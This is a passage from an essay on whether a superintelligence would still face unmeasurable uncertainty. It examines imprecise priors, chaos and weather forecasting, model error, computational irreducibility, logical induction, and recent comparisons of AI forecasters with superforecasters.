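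The cube factory problem therefore matters most where there are few cases to observe, and Clifton focuses on the extreme case, a prior over the laws of nature themselves. The usual principle here is Occam's razor, which favours simpler theories, but there is no agreed way to measure how simple a law is. Solomonoff's measure depends on the choice of language, and an agent that rejects some languages as silly may still find several others equally natural. Clifton thinks superintelligent versions of ourselves might judge some theories clearly simpler than others but be unable to rank other pairs, which would leave them with a credal set.

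One Bayesian answer is to apply the principle of indifference only to the quantities that explain the rest. If the factory's machine picks a random length and cuts the sides to fit, the agent should spread its credence evenly over lengths. Clifton accepts that this might work for the starting conditions of the universe, but doubts that it works for laws. For instance, it is unclear what it would mean to spread credence evenly over all the ways gravity might weaken with distance.

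A coin raises the same problem as the cubes for a Bayesian who says that a single prior can represent ignorance. The Beta prior with γ = 0.5 and λ = 2 seems a fair description of knowing nothing about the coin, because it spreads credence evenly over every possible bias, but it does not spread credence evenly over the square of the bias.

Savage gave up the search for a unique prior. He accepted that honest people who share all their evidence might still disagree, and wrote that this "does not distress me". On this view a rational agent has one sharp prior, but neither its evidence nor the practical arguments for sharpness determine which one.

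Clifton treats it as a serious possibility, not a proven fact, that no principle could pick out one prior. A better mind might find what we have missed, as Keynes's theory also allowed, but more data or longer calculations would not by themselves reveal it.

### Belot's objection

The philosopher Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that a sharp Bayesian can also be too confident that it will eventually reach the truth. Suppose an agent reads an endless sequence of bits and wants to know whether it eventually settles into a repeating pattern. A long enough repetition will always persuade the agent that it has, and a long enough irregular stretch will always persuade it otherwise, so a sequence that keeps switching between the two will make the agent change its mind forever. Belot argues that no reasonable method is likely to get problems of this kind right, yet the laws of probability require a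 sharp Bayesian to start with a credence of 1 that it will succeed.

Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision*, accepts this argument against sharp credences but thinks it does not carry over neatly to credal sets. He counts that in favour of imprecision. The coin example shows how a credal set can represent less confidence than its members do. An agent with any single Beta prior is certain that they will learn the coin's bias, but does not expect the set of all Beta priors to narrow.

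This modesty can have a drawback, because the same set never learns. Walley's set does learn, and its members all assign probability 1 to its interval closing in on the coin's true bias. So an agent can have a credal set without being modest, and a set wide enough to be modest may be too wide to learn from its evidence. More computing power would not answer Belot's question either, because any finite stretch of bits could be the start of a sequence that eventually repeats or of one that never does.

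## Does chaos leave a superintelligence with unmeasurable uncertainty or only with chance?

A reasoner that already knew the laws of nature would not have to infer them from a finite record of observations. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the exact state of everything at one moment, and could calculate without limit. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for it. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) separates this intelligence's three powers: unlimited calculation, knowledge of the exact laws and knowledge of the exact starting state.

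A superintelligence could come closer than people to knowing the laws that govern a system and having the computing power to apply them, although no one can calculate the results of some processes ahead of time. It could never know the exact starting state, because every measuring instrument has limited precision. For many systems this hardly matters. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead from slightly inaccurate observations, because the errors grow slowly. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

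### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error δ, and errors grow at a steady rate λ. After a time t the error is roughly δ × e^(λt), where e is about 2.718. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until δ × e^(λt) = Δ. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better instruments extend it slowly. If errors double every day, halving the initial error adds one day. Making the instruments a thousand times more precise adds about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more. Once the calculation is accurate, more computing power doesn't extend the horizon, because the error growth rate λ depends on the system and not on the forecaster.

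Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the prediction horizon for an idealised table where a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres wide. If two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit its edge at points where it faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least 2L/R × d, or 5d, apart.

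Twelve bounces multiply the initial error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disc could miss it. Measuring a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit in principle, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a more exact position means a less exact speed. But for something as heavy as a pinball, the limit is much smaller. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it is around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. The jostling atoms on a real disc's surface would spoil the forecast sooner. Even without them, the error would reach the size of a disc after about 22 bounces, so a superintelligence could forecast only ten more bounces than Heninger's limit allows.

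### How far ahead can weather forecasts reach?

Meteorologists have long put the limit on detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained why this limit might be stricter than the horizon formula suggests. Errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the large ones. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from medium-sized systems to the largest, four days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, two days for the step before that, and so on. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, never exceeds 16 days, however small the error was at the start. Scientists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

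AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many measures, but they lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained one on past weather and found that its forecasts were useful for 9.1 days, meaning that they kept a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real weather pattern. Tiny initial errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but in the AI models they grew at the same slow rate whatever their size.

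Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small, fast events. They tested this on a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on occasional snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. In models trained on the full data, errors grew rapidly, as they do in the real system, and forecasts were about seven times worse. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days.

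So these models seem to do well by learning the average effect of small eddies instead of following each one, which could make their probabilities less reliable. Forecasters often estimate the probability of rain by running a model many times from slightly different starting states and counting how many runs produce rain. If the runs drift apart too slowly, the forecast will be overconfident. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open how much this harms forecasts weeks ahead, and whether it helps explain why AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tests four recent AI models, concludes that such models need better physical constraints to predict extreme events reliably.

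Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit on weather prediction. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the actual weather, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted against 32 days of later weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill 33.

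The method needs a record of the weather to be predicted, and nobody knows how to find such starting states in advance. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since they cut its error four days ahead by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent. Vonich and Hakim nevertheless argue that the atmosphere must be predictable for at least a month at large scales, and that errors in small eddies may affect large systems only weakly. The adjustments may instead have carried information about the later weather into the starting state. A superintelligence might forecast well past two weeks, but the evidence so far comes from hindsight.

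### Chance beyond the horizon

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster may still know the probabilities exactly. Frigg and colleagues use the example of fish that breed quickly in a pond. Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. Each week the new value is

4x(1 − x).

If x is 0.3 this week, it will be 0.84 next week and about 0.54 the week after. Errors double each week on average, so a measurement accurate to one part in a million no longer helps predict the value after about 20 weeks. But over a long period, the share of weeks in which the value is below x settles at (2/π) × arcsin(√x). For x = 0.25, this is exactly one third.

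Suppose two superintelligences disagree about how many fish there are today. One spreads its credence evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, and the other between 0.6 and 0.9. The weekly rule stretches and folds both distributions until they look the same, so both assign a credence of one third to the value being below 0.25 on a given date far in the future. They reach this agreement without new data, whereas coin flippers with different priors needed a long record of flips to come this close.

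This is ordinary risk, and odds could be set on next year's fish population. Weather forecasts a few days ahead are similar, because forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. For this reason, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not count the weather as Knightian uncertainty, and he argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that such uncertainty needs a source other than chaos.

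### When the regime changes

Long-run statistics can change when the process that produces them changes. Suppose pollution lowers the 4 in the pond's rule to 3.83. The chaos eventually dies out, and the population settles into a three-week cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. Under the old rule the population was between 0.6 and 0.9 in about 23 per cent of weeks, but in the new cycle it never is. Someone who relied on the old record would badly overestimate the chance of finding it in that range.

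A superintelligence that knew how pollution affects fish, and how much pollution to expect, could calculate the new statistics for the fish. If the pollution depends on farming laws that nobody has passed yet, the superintelligence's probabilities for the fish are no better than its probabilities for the laws. Chaos adds only a little to the difficulty, which comes mostly from forecasting politics.

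Some chaotic systems have several regimes and stay in one for a very long time. A thousand years of records from one regime may give little evidence about how often the system switches or how it behaves afterwards. For example, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, note that some climate models predict a massive collapse of ocean circulation in the North Atlantic as the world warms, while others with similar equations for ocean mixing do not. In such cases a forecaster has to rely on the model rather than the record, and the model may be slightly wrong.

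### Small errors in the model

Frigg and colleagues argue that a slightly wrong law is a worse problem than an inexact starting state. In their story, Laplace's intelligence has two apprentices who can both calculate without limit. The senior apprentice knows the true law for how the number of fish in a pond changes, but knows only roughly how many fish there are. The freshman knows no more about the number of fish and also has a slightly wrong law. He uses 4x(1 − x), while the true law contains an extra term that never changes the next week's value by more than 0.005.

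Each apprentice applies their own law to the same 1,024 possible starting values. After four weeks their probabilities still overlap fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlap, so the freshman gives high probabilities to results that don't happen and low ones to results that do. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment from 2,048 randomly chosen starting points, the two forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of cases. The senior apprentice is no longer certain, but her probabilities are still as good as her information allows. The freshman's have become misleading, and he can't tell this from his calculation.

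In the original example, the two forecasts look alike again after 16 and 32 weeks because both approach long-run statistics that happen to be similar. The freshman's forecasts are therefore good at first, then badly wrong, then good again but vague. Frigg and colleagues warn that forecasts for other systems may not become good again, since a model and the real system need not have similar long-run statistics.

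The freshman then opens a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, and sets the odds from his model. His customers know nothing he doesn't and follow simple rules, such as always staking a tenth of their money on results that he gives a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. Seven of nine customers multiply their money at least tenfold within 2,500 rounds. When the game is rerun 2,048 times with a casino that starts with £1 million, the casino usually goes bust after a few rounds and never lasts longer than about 40.

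He can stay in business if he refuses to treat any result as less likely than 0.2, so that a winning £1 bet never returns more than £5. He might then price a bet on a result as if its probability were 0.95, and a bet against it as if the probability of it not happening were 0.2. The two figures add up to 1.15, so they can't both be probabilities. Frigg and colleagues conclude that someone who knows their model is imperfect should not turn its output into sharp credences. The casino example doesn't quite establish this, because a bookmaker with sharp credences would add a margin too, as the insurers at Lloyd's did.

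A Bayesian would say that the freshman should have spread his credence over many models instead of trusting one completely. Frigg and colleagues reply that nobody can define the class of all possible models, that there is no natural way to spread credence over it, and that the models he could use might not include the true one. Solomonoff's prior addresses only some of these objections, because it still depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

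Nabergall and colleagues report that most small changes to climate and weather models make little difference, though they agree that some matter a great deal. About a week before Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the main European weather model predicted the landfall very accurately, while an American one forecast that the storm would head out to sea. Nabergall's group objects to the pond example because its extra term is unusual. Frigg and colleagues count two laws as close if their forecasts for the next week nearly agree. Any extra term passes this test if it is small enough, so some close laws will later give very different forecasts and others will always agree. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that scientists have to judge each model on the evidence.

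Frigg and Smith (2022) argue in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. They restate their claim for structurally unstable models, in which, roughly, a small change in the equations can change the pattern of behaviour. They say that any error in such a model's equations limits in principle how useful its probabilities can be for making decisions. The two sides disagree mainly about how often this problem arises in practice, which a single example can't settle.

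Whether a reasoner can escape the freshman's problem depends largely on whether it can check its forecasts. A superintelligence that counted the fish every week would soon notice that its law was off by up to 0.005 and could correct it. It could do the same with weather forecasts, which it can test every day. For the climate of the 2080s, it would have to rely on physics and on how well its model reproduced the past, which may differ from the future. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, advise people to base decisions on their best estimate of what will happen in the real world, not on what is optimal in an imperfect model. When a forecast can't be tested, that estimate must include a judgement about how wrong the model is, and that judgement may be no better supported than the probabilities Keynes distrusted.

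### Could nature itself lack probabilities?

Aaronson proposes a physical source of Knightian uncertainty that better theories and instruments would not remove. He argues that quantum randomness alone does not create this uncertainty. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probability precisely, so the decay is a case of risk.

In quantum mechanics, the probability of each measurement result depends on the state of the measured system. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, gives either 0 or 1. A physicist who can prepare many qubits in the same way can measure them all and estimate the probability of a 1. If there is only one qubit and nobody knows where it came from, measuring it gives one result and destroys the original state. Copying the qubit first would allow the same estimate, but by the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can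 copy an unknown quantum state.

A superintelligence might still work out the probability from the qubit's history, for example by examining the laser that produced it. Aaronson asks whether some qubits have no such source and instead carry a state that goes back to the beginning of the universe. He calls these "freebits". No known law gives a probability distribution for the universe's first state, so he suggests describing a freebit by a set of possible states, much as a credal set describes an imprecise credence. Chaos could amplify a freebit's effects to everyday scale. One photon might change the behaviour of a single channel in a nerve cell, and eventually a person's decision. Even the best possible predictor would then have no warranted probability for that decision.

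Every step of this is speculative. Nobody has found a freebit. Aaronson considers light left over from the early universe, which still reaches the Earth, but points out that it dates from 380,000 years after the Big Bang, that the hot gas that emitted it may count as a source like the laser, and that somebody deep in a mine would receive none of it. Nobody knows how quickly a brain could amplify so small a difference, or whether the photon would leave other traces that a predictor could read.

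Chaos could even work against the proposal. In a system like the pond, where ordinary noise also affects the result, a freebit would change the eventual number of fish without changing the probabilities, because every starting point leads to the same long-run statistics. A freebit makes a probability unknowable only if its effect on that probability survives this mixing. Aaronson remains sceptical of his own picture and claims only that it is coherent and testable. The picture would be false if physicists could trace every qubit to a source like the laser.

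Even if freebits exist, a committed Bayesian could put a prior over their possible states and calculate a precise credence. But new data would not correct a poor prior the way they would for a coin, because each freebit can be measured only once and there may be no similar ones to learn from.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger concludes more broadly from pinball that people who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. His own account of expert players counts against this. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the discs. They can score highly without predicting twelve bounces because they choose shots that require predicting only one.

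An agent can also control the chaotic part by correcting errors before they grow large. If a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce and place it to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next nudge, however long the game lasted. If it could act only once every twelve bounces, it would need to place the ball with atomic precision. The agent's predictions have to stay accurate for longer than the time between corrections, but not for the whole plan. Engineers use the same approach to hold plasma in place in fusion reactors, with magnets that react within thousandths of a second.

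Frequent correction also protects against small model errors. If the freshman recounted the fish every week and added or removed a few, his law would never be wrong by more than 0.005 before his next correction. Sensitivity to small changes helps him, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. A superintelligence with fast sensors and machines could therefore control many systems whose distant future it couldn't predict.

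An agent can control a chaotic system only while it stays in contact with the system and can push hard enough. Someone who disturbs the air today will probably change the weather a month from now, but can't know how. To get the weather they wanted, they would have to keep measuring and pushing across the whole atmosphere. Losing radio contact with a spacecraft also limits control, as does a rival who is steering too.

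Some plans don't require predicting or controlling a particular event. A city can build a sea wall without knowing when the next great storm will come or being able to divert it. But how high the wall should be depends on how often very large storms come, and a changing climate can make old records a poor guide to their frequency.

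## What stays uncertain when the laws and the starting point are known?

Unlike the intelligence Laplace imagined, a superintelligence would have limited computing power. Even if it knew a system's laws and exact starting state, it might have to work through every step to learn what the system will do. Wolfram (1985) called this property computational irreducibility in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, and suspected that it is common in nature.

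### A rule with no known shortcut

His favourite example is rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells coloured by a fixed rule. A new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. The new cell is black if the left neighbour is black and the other two are white, or if the left neighbour is white and at least one of the others is black. The first row is endless and white except for one black cell. If we write 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, each centred under the last, so the middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1.

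Rule 30 and its starting row completely determine the center column, yet the column looks like a record of coin tosses. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* reports that its first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white. A billion tosses of a fair coin would land at least that far from an even split about one time in nine. Finding a cell twice as far down the column by filling in the rows above it takes roughly four times the work, because the rows get wider as well as more numerous.

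Rule 150 does have a shortcut. Under this rule, a new cell is black if one or all three of the cells above it are black. The *n*th cell in the column next to the centre is black if *n* written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. One billion has 30 binary digits, and the last nine are zeros, so we know the billionth cell is black without filling in any rows. Wolfram has offered $10,000 to anyone who settles whether finding the *n*th cell of rule 30's middle column always takes effort at least proportional to *n*. The question was still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* on Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a website about such problems.

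Wolfram's argument starts from the fact that computers are physical systems. He argues that a shortcut for predicting a system needs a more sophisticated calculation than the one the system performs. If the system can act as a general-purpose computer, no calculation is more sophisticated, so no shortcut works for everything the system might do. Rule 110, a simple automaton, can act as a general-purpose computer. Wolfram expects that rule 30 can too, but has not proved it. Even a general-purpose computer performs some calculations that have shortcuts.

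Irreducibility means a predictor can't skip steps, but it may still be able to run them faster than the process does. If a process takes one step a second and a computer can simulate a billion steps a second, the computer gets through almost 32 years of the process in one second. The limit matters when the process runs as fast as the predictor or is too big for it to simulate. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, and storing a single byte about each would take 25 trillion one-terabyte drives.

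### Questions that no method can always answer

Chaos alone does not make a process hard to calculate. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, shows this with a system whose state is an endless row of 0s and 1s with a marker in the middle. At each step the row moves one place past the marker. Digits far from the marker represent tiny differences in the starting state, and these differences grow as the digits approach it, so the system is chaotic. Someone who knew only the nearest 20 digits could predict about 20 steps, but someone who knew the whole row could immediately name the digit that will reach the marker after a million steps, because it is now a million places away.

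Moore then changed the rule so that each step rewrites a few digits beside the marker and moves the row left or right, depending on which digits were there. This lets the row work as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Moore showed that a single particle bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors could follow such a rule, with the particle's position standing for the row.

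Suppose the particle enters a certain region if and only if the program it is running stops. To predict whether it will ever get there, we must know whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no method can answer it for every program. If such a method existed, a program could apply it to itself and then do the opposite of what the method predicted, as in Putnam's argument.

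In the fish pond, long-run statistics gave forecasters good probabilities after they had lost track of the details. For Moore's systems, no general method can calculate even the long-run averages. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that limits like these are "inviolable". He has also proved that no device can correctly predict everything about the universe that contains it.

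People can still settle particular cases of an undecidable problem. Moore mentions a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. In 1990 nobody knew whether it would stop, but Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later, so we now know that it never will. Undecidability also applies only to questions with no deadline. Anyone can find out whether the particle arrives within a million bounces by calculating a million bounces, and most decisions depend on what happens by some date. A real particle also couldn't compute for long, because it would have to store the far parts of the tape in ever finer details of its position, which the jostling of atoms would soon erase.

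### Coarse questions about irreducible processes

People rarely need to know every detail of a system. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Physicists can still predict the air's pressure and temperature.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether the same is true of the 256 simplest automata, which include rules 30, 110 and 150. They divided each row into blocks of a few cells, gave every block a single colour, and searched for a new rule that would predict the blocks' colours exactly without using the cells inside them. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256.

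Rule 146, for instance, looks random cell by cell. But if we group its cells in threes and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow a much simpler rule. Every three steps, a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so a stretch of black blocks loses one block from each end. If a row's only black blocks are one stretch of 21, none will be left after 33 steps, whatever the colours of the other cells.

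A more everyday example is traffic on a one-lane road. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld model it with rule 184, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. They group the cells in pairs to get a rule with three states, which correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. This rule predicts where the jams will be without following individual cars.

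A process can therefore be irreducible in detail and still easy to predict in outline. This weakens the argument of Townsend, Hunt and colleagues that irreducibility limits what AI can do for entrepreneurs. Even if an economy is irreducible, someone might be able to predict its inflation rate.

The figure of 240 makes the result look stronger than it is. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and their simplest description of it amounts to the fact that one pattern of five cells never appears after the first row, which is hardly useful. Their other descriptions of rule 110 only merge patterns whose differences don't affect its later behaviour. A shareholder who wants to know whether a firm will survive can't switch to an easier question. The method also failed on 16 rules, including rule 30. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they lacked the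 computing power. They argue that nearly every automaton has a coarse description if the blocks are big enough, but they do not show that it would answer a question anyone wants to ask.

### Credences about unproved statements

A reasoner that must act before a calculation finishes needs a credence about the result, but orthodox probability theory doesn't allow it to be uncertain. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Because a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Credal sets don't help, because every distribution in the set obeys the same laws and gives the true digit a probability of 1.

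Garrabrant and colleagues replace these laws with a weaker requirement, based on an imaginary market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. As in Ramsey's method, the reasoner's credence is the price at which it will both buy and sell. A slow theorem prover publishes new proofs each day. The traders are computer programs that choose their trades in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

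Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader could buy a share every day, and each would be worth $1 once the proof appeared. The reasoner has to raise its price to prevent the trader from making unlimited profits.

The same pressure applies to statements that nobody has yet proved. Suppose the reasoner prices shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents, for digits too far along to calculate in time, and each share pays $1 if the statement is true. If a tenth of these digits turn out to be 7s, a trader who sells one share for each digit pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps 5. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, provided that no quick method can guess these digits better than chance.

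Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the requirement. Each day their algorithm combines more traders from a list of the possible ones, limits their budgets and gives less weight to those later in the list. It then sets prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. It also learns patterns before it has proofs of them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but proving this takes one day for the first input, ten for the second, a hundred for the third, and so on. After enough cases, the algorithm will be confident by day *n* that the output for the *n*th input is 0, 1 or 2, long before the proof arrives.

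Some statements will never have a proof or a disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market which paid out only on proofs would estimate whether a statement is provable, not whether it is true. Logical induction avoids this by also valuing combinations of shares. If the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, a trader who holds a share in each has at least $1, even if nobody can ever prove either one. At prices of 20 and 30 cents, the pair would be a bargain, so the prices have to rise until they add up to at least $1.

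### Is the number warranted?

A 10 percent probability that a distant digit of pi has a given value is about as well grounded as the odds on a die. Every logical inductor would approach that probability, because there are endlessly many similar digits.

For a single conjecture, however, an inductor's price on a given day depends on how its algorithm orders and weights the traders, so two inductors can disagree. If the conjecture has a proof, both prices will eventually approach $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computer can work out in general how long this will take. The requirement also doesn't fix the price on any particular day. Someone could change an inductor's prices on the first thousand days to almost anything, and it would still be an inductor, because traders could gain only a limited amount from the change.

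Credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in an unproved conjecture can both be defensible for a reasoner with a given computing budget. Choosing between them resembles choosing the programming language in Solomonoff induction. Checking many cases doesn't always settle whether a conjecture is true. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan thought that a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number was always too high. Every count of primes has fit his claim, but Wolfram notes that the estimate must be too low for some number below 10³¹⁷.

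### What more capability would remove

Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which had "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that it has passed several independent checks. The proof ended 167 years of uncertainty without any new observations. A superintelligence could presumably do the same for many other conjectures.

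Greater intelligence would not help in the same way with an irreducible process. Suppose a company sets thousands of AI agents to trade with one another for a month on the fastest computers available. A superintelligence knows all their code and starting conditions, and wants to predict which agent will end up richest. If the process is irreducible and no simplified description of it answers the question, the superintelligence needs a month on equally fast computers. More computers may not shorten this, since each trade depends on earlier ones.

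A superintelligence would be in a similar position about its own thinking. If it could quickly work out what it would conclude after a month of thought, it would not need to think for a month. Logical inductors handle this by giving more weight to their later credences than to their current ones.

### Is any of this Knightian?

Whether an irreducible process leaves Knightian uncertainty depends on whether there are similar cases to learn from. A billion earlier cells in rule 30's middle column support a credence of 0.5 that the two-billionth is black, so a casino could take bets on it. The superintelligence might also find well-founded probabilities for the trading agents by running many small versions of their market. But if it had no reason to think that small markets resemble the full one, it would have no basis for a particular probability until the month was over. This fits the definition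 of Knightian uncertainty, even though the superintelligence already has every fact that determines the outcome.

Undecidable questions can leave uncertainty that no calculation can remove. If a statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, a logical inductor's price for it stays strictly between $0 and $1 forever, and no discovery will show which price was right. This matters little for decisions with deadlines, but a bet with no deadline, such as one that Moore's particle will never arrive, might never be settled.

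Keynes's example of interest rates twenty years ahead could be a more serious case. Even a superintelligence that knew the exact state of every bank and household might be unable to calculate the rate before the twenty years were over. But this would be true only if no manageable description of the economy predicted interest rates, and such a description could exist even if the economy's details can't be calculated faster than they unfold.

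## What does the record of AI forecasters show?

Checking a twenty-year forecast of interest rates takes twenty years, but forecasts over weeks or months can be checked soon enough to build a record. Since 2024 several groups have regularly put the same questions about politics, economics and science to AI systems and to expert human forecasters. If people get these questions wrong mainly because of human limits, AI systems should overtake them and keep getting better at forecasting as they become more capable.

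### The Brier score

Many of these comparisons use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, if a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that a central bank will raise its interest rate at its next meeting, they score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

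If the forecaster says 0.8 before ten meetings and the bank raises the rate at eight of them, their average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Saying 0.7 or 0.9 every time would have scored 0.17. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating the probability they believe, but the penalty for a small miss is slight.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who knows that each event has a probability of exactly 0.8 cannot expect to average better than 0.16. If each event had a probability of 0.95, a forecaster who knew this could expect to average about 0.05. Two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions or the scores have been adjusted for difficulty.

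### AI systems against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are questions that a computer generates from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. The other half are questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. ForecastBench compares the AI systems with 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

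*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would bring them level with the superforecasters in November 2026.

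In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This was a little earlier than expected. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems were compared with two-year-old forecasts from people who mostly worked alone, although forecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute also says that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

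In spring 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, with the ten best bots on 99 questions. The questions ranged from elections to natural science, and all were settled by May. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts into one and compared the probabilities the two teams had given to what actually happened. A score of 0 means a tie. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual result about a fifth less probability than the Pros did.

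Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

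The bots showed no improvement for a year, then closed nearly all of the gap. The best individual people still had an edge in the summer, when four of the ten Pros outranked every bot. Open competitions were about as close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first.

Forecasting skill has risen with capability over two years, but a newer model doesn't always score higher than its predecessor. In spring 2026 Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt. The bot running GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other bots, while its successor GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 and an older model, o3, averaged 8.5, though the margins of error overlap. None of these simple bots reached the top ten in the main tournament, where competitors used similar models in elaborate systems that searched and checked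 the news.

### Borrowing the market's answer

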